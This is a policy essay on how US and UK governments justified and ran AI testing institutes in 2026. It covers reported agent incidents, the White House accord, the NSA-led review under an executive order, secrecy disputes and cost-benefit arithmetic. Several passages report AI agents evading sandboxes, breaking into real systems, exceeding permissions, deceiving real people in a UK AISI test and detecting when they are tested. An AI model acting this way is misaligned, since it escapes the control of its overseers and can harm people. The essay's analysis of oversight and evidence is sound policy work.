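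Some of the reaction went further than the evidence. In the R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026), Mark Dalton blamed a "panic response" on descriptions that make language models sound too human. His warning is fair, and Anthropic had made a version of this mistake in July when it treated Claude's statements as beliefs. But the reruns record whether a model attacked as the evidence changed, and that result doesn't depend on how anyone describes the models.

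Other commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the models' power, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic wants a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and the incidents support its case. But the theory fits the other facts poorly. UK AISI, which has no model to sell, reported failures in its own testing, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over Hugging Face.

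This resembles the British government scientists' scenario, in which agents hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks. None of it shows the AI that people feared most in 2023, one that resists human control to protect its own aims.

### Washington's response

American politicians took up the incidents quickly, mostly as a matter of national security. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited it as a reason for the federal government to lead the testing of frontier models. In August, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked the treasury secretary about oversight of unreleased models and also wanted to protect American AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, raised the same worry about the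 Chinese model Kimi K3, quoting a researcher's warning to the Commerce Department that the model had no guardrails against cheating or escaping its sandbox.

Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

A few groups still made the loss-of-control argument without recasting it as a security concern. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that wrote to the Senate about "loss-of-control incidents" and "plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. The incidents are good evidence for its complaint that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies, but much weaker evidence of a risk to humanity's survival.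 The models in the Anthropic and UK AISI cases were trying to finish an exercise, and none of the known damage was close to catastrophic.

Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he published what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, called by its formal title, The White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. They agreed to:

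- keep internal controls that monitor both the capabilities and the alignment of their models
- give their oversight staff enough authority to act on problems
- have external auditors check that the controls work
- have an independent committee of the board review progress

One purpose of these measures is to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The president was asking American companies to watch for unintended behaviour in their own models, sixteen months after Lutnick had told CAISI to look for malicious behaviour in those of adversaries.

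The accord is weak on enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no penalties, and TechSpot noted that companies could apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. ABC News reported that in November the administration still had not said how it would check compliance (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls were due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aimed to hold their first board reviews. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the deadlines involved CAISSI.

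Cantwell and a Republican colleague, Mike Rounds, wanted the institute to have a much larger role. On 13 October they wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs the White House's AI task force, and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* quotes them as saying that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" at OpenAI and Anthropic. That number covers everything from escapes to "other unexpected actions", so it can't be compared with the handful of break-ins that Anthropic described.

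The senators asked for CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to test models for serious national security risks. According to Johnson, they listed sandbox evasion and "other autonomous rule-breaking behavior" alongside cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also wanted CAISSI to lead the writing of standards for the places where companies build and test AI, including protections against agents that escape or exceed their permissions.

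### The same hazard in a narrower form

The senators' list returns loss of control to the case for an American institute, though it doesn't use the term. An agent that evades its sandbox and ignores its limits is acting outside human direction, whoever built it and whether or not a foreign state is involved. The incidents also met Lutnick's standard that a risk be demonstrable. An official could reasonably have called this risk speculative in 2025, but by October 2026 it was at least as demonstrable as the biological risk Lutnick had named, for which the largest laboratory trial had found no clear uplift.

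The loss-of-control argument came back, but in a narrower form. The incidents looked like cyberattacks, so they were easy to treat as a security problem. Tests of sandbox evasion would not detect the other danger in the 2023 discussion paper, which was people gradually handing too many decisions to AI. They also would not detect a model that fixes prices for its owner without hacking anything.

The incidents are also poor evidence that the hazard is growing. Many came to light within a few weeks partly because companies had started looking for them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the scene was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems. More capable agents could do more damage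 even if they misbehave less often.

UK AISI uncovered deception that it said had been largely theoretical until recently, which is the sort of discovery ministers had founded it to make. But its own test exposed real people to that deception. The founding papers had treated testing as a way to find danger before it reached the public, and had not considered that a test might be the source. AISI has since promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

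The timing of tests may have to change too. The 2023 plan was to examine models before release, on the assumption that the danger began then. AISI now warns that harm may also come from agents that developers use internally for research. An institute that first sees a model a few days before its launch would be too late to prevent such harm.

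## Secret tests, money and independence

When these incidents came to light in July 2026, President Trump had already ordered a government review of advanced AI models before their release. He gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, rather than to CAISI. The NSA was taking over part of CAISI's work a year after Lutnick had rebuilt the institute's case around national security. News reports in June also revealed that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results.

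### A threshold that only officials know

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Much of the order deals with protecting computer networks. Its third section gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of new models, which works like this:

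1. The departments build a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
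4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners then use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

The order does not name CAISI. The head of NIST, its parent agency, is only one of several officials the departments had to consult.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* pointed out that the government had previously relied on thresholds for computing power. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed such a threshold, but computing power is a crude guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount may differ a good deal in hacking skill. Testing that skill measures the danger more directly, but under Trump's order a developer has to ask the government whether a model is covered.

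The threshold also depends only on cyber skills. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it, even though Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks included biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems could also attract hackers. And a voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese developers.

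Thirty days looks long enough for a fairly full assessment if testers can start immediately. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out, and UK AISI had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorised a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Ten days later, his administration used another power to stop two of them. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, the Commerce Department's export-control office sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, and within ninety minutes the company suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The office lifted its controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy has an interest in making the episode sound alarming,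 but the Congressional Research Service also described the government as requiring a suspension. A developer who saw this might hesitate to turn down a voluntary review.

### From a pause to a refusal

A month before the order, CAISI seemed to be gaining influence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that CAISI had reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

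On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

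Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected and wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His reasons were mostly about competitiveness. He wrote that CAISI's reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that open research helped American developers.

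CAISI published again on 17 July, with an assessment of GLM-5.2, and six days later with joint results with Britain on Kimi K3.

Two days after the 1 August deadline for the testing framework, a White House official said it was finished but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was unclassified, but the official told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

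Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public obtain government records unless an exemption applies, and sued on 1 September. Kratsios's office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document and the two sides reached an agreement in September.

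On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and has the date 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of Trump's order, from May, includes discussion of the government's legal authority.
- Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

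The messages to companies begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. If so, a bank or utility that wasn't already a customer of the developer may have had little chance of early access.

### Accounts that conflict

In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started asking why in August. But Budd had already asked in June, and CAISI published two assessments in July.

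The pause may have taken full effect only after July, or it may have applied only to American models. The second explanation fits the July assessments, which were both about Chinese models. DualChem, the set of chemistry questions released in October, isn't evidence for either explanation because Scale AI published it. If the pause did cover only American models, readers of the published results would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail but see American ones mainly as a comparison.

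The accounts also disagree about whether the framework was finished. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said it "was complete by the deadline". But Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies went to Washington the next day to review the current draft, and it was unclear whether the text was final. CBS News (2026) treated it as final in September. The document dated 31 July supports the White House's account, though officials may have revised it later.

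The government has contradicted itself about whether the framework is classified. In August the White House official treated it as unclassified. In October the government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or the final document may contain secret thresholds. Neither would easily explain why they could not release any of it, since Trump had published an outline of the same process in June. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

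The reporting line is also unclear. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that three senior officials would move from the institute to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the institute. The Associated Press instead described a recent request to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, but in both, the White House was gaining influence over an institute that still formally belonged to the Commerce Department.

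By then the institute was called CAISSI. The new name replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and put innovation before standards. The institute had still used its old name, CAISI, for the July assessments.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Publishing a detailed hacking test would show attackers which methods the government considers possible and which it may have overlooked. Developers could also train on the questions, and if they knew the threshold, they could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid review. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret. UK AISI also withholds some details.

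The NSA also has knowledge that a civilian institute probably lacks. Because it watches foreign hackers, it may be able to compare a model's skills with theirs. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and wanted the two to work together.

These arguments for secrecy apply best to the test questions. They are weaker for the passing threshold, which means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, although a description of the skills needed to reach it might help an attacker. They hardly apply to the procedure, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the qualifications a company needs to become a trusted partner, or from what a developer can do if the NSA's director makes a mistake.

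Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to help. Protect Democracy contrasted the government with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack in August. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Researchers who study such failures can't know whether the government's review tests for them. The order gives little reason to think it does, because the benchmark measures what a model can do in cyber operations, not whether it is likely to break out of a test.

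### The same official sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark badly underestimates a model, for example, the government may not ask to examine it further and may never discover the error.

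The order is less clear than Liu suggests about how much the director decides alone. Three departments develop the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials. The order leaves "such a determination" to the director, but the phrase follows mentions of both determining the threshold and sharing assessments with developers, so it could refer to either. Budd took it to mean that the director decides when to share results. Either way, though, the people consulted also work for the government, and the order gives none of them a veto.

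Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, but another group of experts would have checked the evidence. Liu also proposed that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency.

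The assessors would probably catch technical errors, though their work would take time and money. They would offer less protection against political pressure, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work and the NSA is part of that department. They also wouldn't tell the public anything unless the government let them publish. The second proposal is cheaper and would reveal no test questions. It would also address Protect Democracy's worry that officials might choose partners out of favouritism, which outsiders can't check while the names and criteria are secret.

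### Whether security arguments protect an institute

The American institute's history somewhat supports the idea that a security label protects a testing body. The institute survived the firings of February 2025, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five leading developers. But it was also defended on economic grounds. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune in 2025 that abolishing the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

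The American institute survived, but with a small budget. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. METR proposed two laboratory trials of biological uplift a year, which would cost about $3.8 million at the price of the 2025 trial. The American institute could hardly pay for them, since they would take 38% of its budget, compared with less than 5% of UK AISI's.

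Trump's order didn't provide extra money either, but relied on existing funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA's budget is classified, so the public can't tell how much the government now spends on testing AI.

The institute's leadership was also unstable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and changed its mind within days. The Associated Press called this a firing, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change of plan and withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the institute. Axios reported that Chris Fall then took the job. Fall resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. A part-time acting director is in a weak position to argue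 with the White House over what the institute may publish.

The security argument may have contributed to these problems. If the main reason to test AI is to prevent cyberattacks, why shouldn't the country's cyber agencies do the testing? That question became more pressing after the Mythos Preview results of April 2026, which strengthened the case for government testing but not for having CAISI do it. Trump then made the NSA responsible for the cyber threshold and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the September accord, private auditors hired by the AI companies will check the companies' controls. All three tasks resemble work that CAISI did or could have done.

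Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the White House might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding, but outsiders have no way to notice one when an institute doesn't publish.

Britain's experience suggests that security arguments don't have to lead to secrecy. UK AISI put "security" in its name before "safety" was dropped from the American institute's name, yet in 2026 it published its tests of Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's newest models. It also published a report on the July incident in its own testing, which embarrassed the institute. The NCSC helped with the cyber tests but didn't take over the work.

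But Britain doesn't show that security arguments protect a budget. In 2023, when the body was still a safety institute, ministers promised it steady funding for the rest of the decade. It also began with more money and staff, and any of these advantages could explain its record better than its new name. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blamed the American problems on cuts to agencies, contradictory attitudes to regulation and the influence of outside interests. Those causes could have weakened an institute whatever its name.

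UK AISI is not fully independent either, since it answers to ministers and needs the companies' goodwill to test unreleased models. Even so, in December 2026 the only government test of GPT-6.2 Astra that Americans could read was the British one.

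## Whether security arguments needed less evidence or different evidence

Some of the evidence behind the security case is secret, so outsiders can judge only what governments published. Security arguments may have needed less evidence than the safety arguments of 2023, because governments often act on threats without trials or cost-benefit tests. They may have needed more, because Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Or they may have needed different evidence, with officials relying on measurements of what AI can do and assumptions about hostile people instead of forecasts of how AI systems will behave.

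The last view fits the public record best. But under both framings, governments funded their institutes without showing that testing makes anyone safer.

### Spending on threats without a calculation

In 1998, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone successfully presents it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures, a process they called securitisation. In their account, which *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies to AI, security is a status people give an issue, not an objective condition. If they are right, an official making a security case needs a persuasive threat more than good data. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that abstract threats are easier to present this way because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them.

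Securitisation theory explains the arguments of 2023 better than those of 2025. Human extinction is an extremely abstract threat, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* treats talk of existential risk from AI as an attempt to securitise it. On that reading, Sunak had already securitised AI, though he called the subject safety. In 2025 Kyle and Lutnick moved towards more familiar dangers, such as fraud and hacking, and people can check claims about these against some experience.

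The new label didn't bring CAISI extraordinary powers or money. It had voluntary agreements with developers and about $10 million a year. The government took a drastic step in June 2026 with a directive against two Anthropic models, but the export-control office issued it.

Better evidence that security spending escapes scrutiny comes from another field, homeland security. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated that extra American spending on domestic security in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, together with its indirect costs, came to more than $1 trillion. They searched the Department of Homeland Security's documents and found one published reference to a numerical estimate of risk reduction. They found the likelihood of an attack described only in words such as "high" and "persistent". A National Research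 Council committee that examined the department at Congress's request reported in 2010 that it had "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses.

Mueller and Stewart criticised the department for often ranking targets by relative risk without working out how large the risk was for any of them. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, they observed, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami. Officials leave out the same information in the AI debate when they repeat that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack without giving a rate.

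The department also scored a target's vulnerability and importance out of 80 and the likelihood of an attack out of 20, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore get 80 points out of 100. If the department had multiplied the scores, as standard risk analysis requires, that target would have got zero.

Politics encourages such habits. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who noted that a politician who supports more protection can never be proved wrong. The politician can credit the measures if no attack comes and say the country needed more of them if one does.

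Defenders of AI institutes can reply that Mueller and Stewart were assessing spending of $75 billion a year, about 7,500 times the American institute's budget, and that a government can reasonably spend $10 million on less evidence. Mueller and Stewart also relied on history. They put an American's yearly chance of being killed by a terrorist at about one in 3.5 million, and asked anyone who expected much worse to explain why terrorists would suddenly improve. AI offers at least a possible explanation, since the length of hacking tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. This trend doesn't show how many more attacks to expect, but it is a reason not to rely on past attacks alone.

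Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that talk of an arms race with China has lowered the standard for putting AI into defence systems. They contrasted this with nuclear power, where Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to found risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr still proposed that a nuclear plant's risk to the public should stay below about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that experts should estimate the risk and that democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. Governments have not agreed on a limit of this kind for AI.

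This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the security framing was the cause. Khlaaf and Myers West blamed speculation about existential risk as much as the arms race, so they think the safety framing lowered standards too. British ministers had also funded the safety institute in 2023 mostly because of expert warnings and scenarios.

### The higher bar in "demonstrable"

Officials said they were raising the standard of evidence. Computer Weekly quoted Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking. The institute's director also contrasted data with speculation (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*).

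An advantage of a standard like this is that tests can disprove claims about today's models. For example, CAISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 were evidence against the idea that all Chinese models are easy to hijack. No test available in 2023 could have provided similar evidence against the warnings about extinction.

Bommasani, Arora and other academics had already argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They worried that major laws aimed at poorly understood risks might do more harm than good.

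Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that a high bar for evidence favours dangers that are easy to measure and have happened before. They pointed out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Companies also decide what to disclose about their own systems, so the available evidence depends partly on their choices. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries had spent years calling for more research in order to delay regulation.

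Casper and colleagues still saw a role for evidence in policy. They distinguished rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on some uses of a model, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Some object that such duties are a burden and may lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues replied that leading developers had already committed to much of this work, and that if a legislature goes further because of the new evidence, evidence-based policy is working as it should.

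Government institutes come first on a list of 15 measures for gathering evidence. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, Britain had only one of the 15, an institute.

So these two groups of academics disagree much more about laws than about institutes. An institute that tests models by agreement and can't block a release isn't a highly committal policy. But Lutnick used "demonstrable" to decide what CAISI should study, and a high standard works badly there because an institute that studied only demonstrated risks would rarely discover new ones. In practice, Lutnick didn't apply the word that strictly.

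He could have chosen a broader standard. Two weeks after his statement, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which counted predictions, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence, along with observed harm. Many of the staged tests for loss of control would have qualified under that standard.

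The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Kyle cited the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) by 96 experts, in February 2025.

An institute may ease the dilemma, because it is fairly inexpensive and gathers evidence while the government decides what else to do, but it can't remove the dilemma entirely. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and that it had become more common for models to detect when they were being tested. A government may therefore pay for many more tests and still not know whether to act.

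### Measured models and assumed attackers

An argument about loss of control and an argument about attacks each depend on several uncertain steps. In simplified form, where each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened:

chance of losing control = P(a system is able to escape control) × P(it is disposed to) × P(people fail to stop it)

chance of a successful attack = P(someone wants to attack) × P(they get a capable model) × P(they succeed with it)

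In 2023 researchers could measure almost nothing in the first formula, because no AI system yet had the abilities needed to escape. The second looked easier because testers could measure something close to its last step, and nobody needed persuading that criminals and hostile states exist. The security framing therefore let officials use test results for current systems instead of a forecast about future ones, and assume there would be attackers.

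That last assumption is risky. Mueller and Stewart recount that after the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. By 2005 the FBI and other agencies had found no true sleeper cells. The Department of Homeland Security's main plan for protecting infrastructure in 2009 included only two paragraphs on what terrorists were like. Such enemies plainly existed, but officials had greatly overestimated their numbers in the country and their abilities.

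The same mistake is possible with AI. Test scores can show that a model is able to break into a company's network, but not how much risk that ability adds. It adds a lot if many people want to break in and lack only the skill, and much less if most criminals already get what they want with old methods, as Sanabria thought in 2026.

The change in evidence was also not clear-cut. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, leaders of the British institute, looked back on its founding and quoted a warning from Britain's cyber agency that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyberattacks within two years. This was a forecast, like those about loss of control and the Action Plan's warning in 2025.

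Researchers learned to measure parts of the loss-of-control formula, first in staged tests and then, in 2026, when agents broke into real systems. Ministers were slower to change their argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in December 2025, Narayan (2025) justified attention to the risk by saying that many experts took it seriously, and said UK AISI's role was to build the evidence. Sunak had made much the same argument two years earlier.

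Even the measured step depends on choices testers make. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. An official who quotes a score as a hard fact is also relying on a tester's decision about how much computing power to allow.

### Five justifications compared

Bengio and colleagues noted that some risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities, now have robust evidence, while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The strength of the evidence can also vary within a single risk. For example, researchers may have good evidence that a hazard exists but none about how likely it is to cause serious harm.

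The table rates the public evidence as of December 2026. "Measured" means someone tested or counted the thing itself. "Inferred" means they measured something else and reasoned from it. "Asserted" means officials or experts gave a judgement without data that could settle the question. "Absent" means there was neither evidence nor a clear judgement.

| Justification | Does the hazard exist? | How likely is serious harm? | How bad would it be? | Is it growing? | Does an institute reduce it? |
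|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Measured: attackers have used AI models | Asserted: official forecasts | Asserted | Inferred from test scores | Inferred from flaws fixed |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Inferred from written trials | Asserted: forecasters' estimates | Inferred from how viruses spread; asserted for chemistry | Inferred from test scores | Inferred from safeguards fixed |
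| Chinese models | Measured for weak safeguards; absent for backdoors | Absent | Asserted | Inferred from downloads | Asserted |
| Competition with China | Measured: American companies use Chinese models | Asserted | Asserted | Inferred from benchmarks, with conflicting results | Asserted |
| Loss of control | Measured in a narrow form | Asserted: experts disagree | Asserted | Inferred from models' abilities | Asserted |

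Some of these ratings are debatable. For instance, Anthropic's records of attackers using its models count as a measurement, though outsiders could check very little of its most important case.

All the measurements in the table concern whether the hazard exists. Biological and chemical weapons are the only one of the five justifications without such a measurement, although Lutnick called both risks demonstrable. Nobody has measured the likelihood of serious harm for any of the five, so the security arguments have no clear advantage over loss of control on that question.

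Much of the best evidence, including the evidence on loss of control, came after the governments changed their case, so a version of the table made at the time of the change would have had fewer measurements.

### What an institute must achieve to pay for itself

Governments can assess a measure without knowing exactly how well it works. Mueller and Stewart calculated the benefit of security spending by multiplying three numbers:

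benefit = (yearly chance of a successful attack) × (loss from the attack) × (share of the risk that the measure removes)

They assumed that the extra $75 billion a year removed 45% of the risk, which they considered very generous, and calculated how many attacks a year there would otherwise have to be for the money to be well spent. The answer was 1,667, or more than four a day, if each attack caused $100 million in damage, and 33 if each caused $5 billion, roughly an upper limit for the London bombings of 2005.

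The same break-even test works for an AI institute. Suppose it costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss L from p₀ to p₁. It pays for itself if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ C, or p₀ − p₁ ≥ C ÷ L

With the American institute's budget of $10 million and a possible loss of $10 billion, C ÷ L is 0.001, so the institute has to lower the yearly chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. UK AISI, which costs about eight times as much, would have to lower it by 0.8 points.

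How hard that is depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss without the institute | Share of the risk a $10 million institute must remove | Share an $80 million institute must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 100% | Cannot break even |

A bigger possible loss makes the test much easier to pass. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 at about 0.2%. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the American institute would have to lower that chance by only 0.001 percentage points to pass, or one two-hundredth of the risk.

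The test is easy to abuse because almost any budget passes if the imagined loss is large enough. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, even the $75 billion a year would have been worth it if it had prevented one nuclear explosion in Manhattan every 30 years. They quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier, who complained that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". Mueller and Stewart argued that anyone who really fears nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it. Likewise, a government that justifies its AI institute by the danger of a pandemic should fund work on biological risk, and can't use the same argument to defend testing whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

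Preventing smaller, more frequent losses can also cover an institute's cost. An institute with an annual budget of $10 million would pay for itself if it prevented one fraud like the $25 million deepfake case every two and a half years, though nobody has shown that testing general-purpose models prevents any such fraud.

The share of the risk that an institute removes is the hardest number to estimate. A contract notice on the British government's Find a Tender service describes UK AISI's mission as minimising surprise from advances in AI, so the institute mainly produces information. Information lowers the risk only if it leads someone to act differently. Developers and private firms also test models, and flaws they would have found without the institute do not count toward its share.

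An invented example shows how these steps affect the result. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals get past a leading model's safeguards and cause $10 billion in damage. The institute finds a fifth of the flaws they would have used. The developer had missed all of these, and fixes half of them in time. This removes 10% of the risk, or 0.2 percentage points, and prevents an expected $20 million in damage a year. But if half of the criminals the institute stops succeed with an open-weight model instead, the benefit falls to $10 million, which would just cover the American institute's costs and fall far short of the British one's.

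A full accounting of the downsides of testing should also include more than an institute's budget. Developers spend staff time helping the testers and lose money when a release is delayed. Tests can also do harm. In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). The accounting should include the chance that the next such test does real damage.

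The British government doesn't seem to have published a calculation of this kind, or any study of UK AISI's effect. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and one aim of the department's policy on evaluating its own work is to maximise value for money. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, published its audit of the department's accounts in July 2026 (listed in the NAO's *Science and innovation*), but a financial audit doesn't assess whether an institute works.

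In February 2026 Parliament asked the government how adequate its risk modelling for frontier AI was. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the institute's role but gave no assessment. In another answer the same day, Narayan said that the government had "improved AI model security", which is at least a claim about an effect. In June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister defended the institute by saying that developers gave it early access because they respected it. The institute needs this access to be useful, but access does not by itself improve safety.

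Lutnick offered no calculation either when he relaunched the American institute in 2025.

### Flaws found and fixed

The best defence of the governments is that nobody can run a trial of rare catastrophes. Suppose an institute cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then:

- without the institute, 0.99^10, or 90.4%
- with the institute, 0.991^10, or 91.4%

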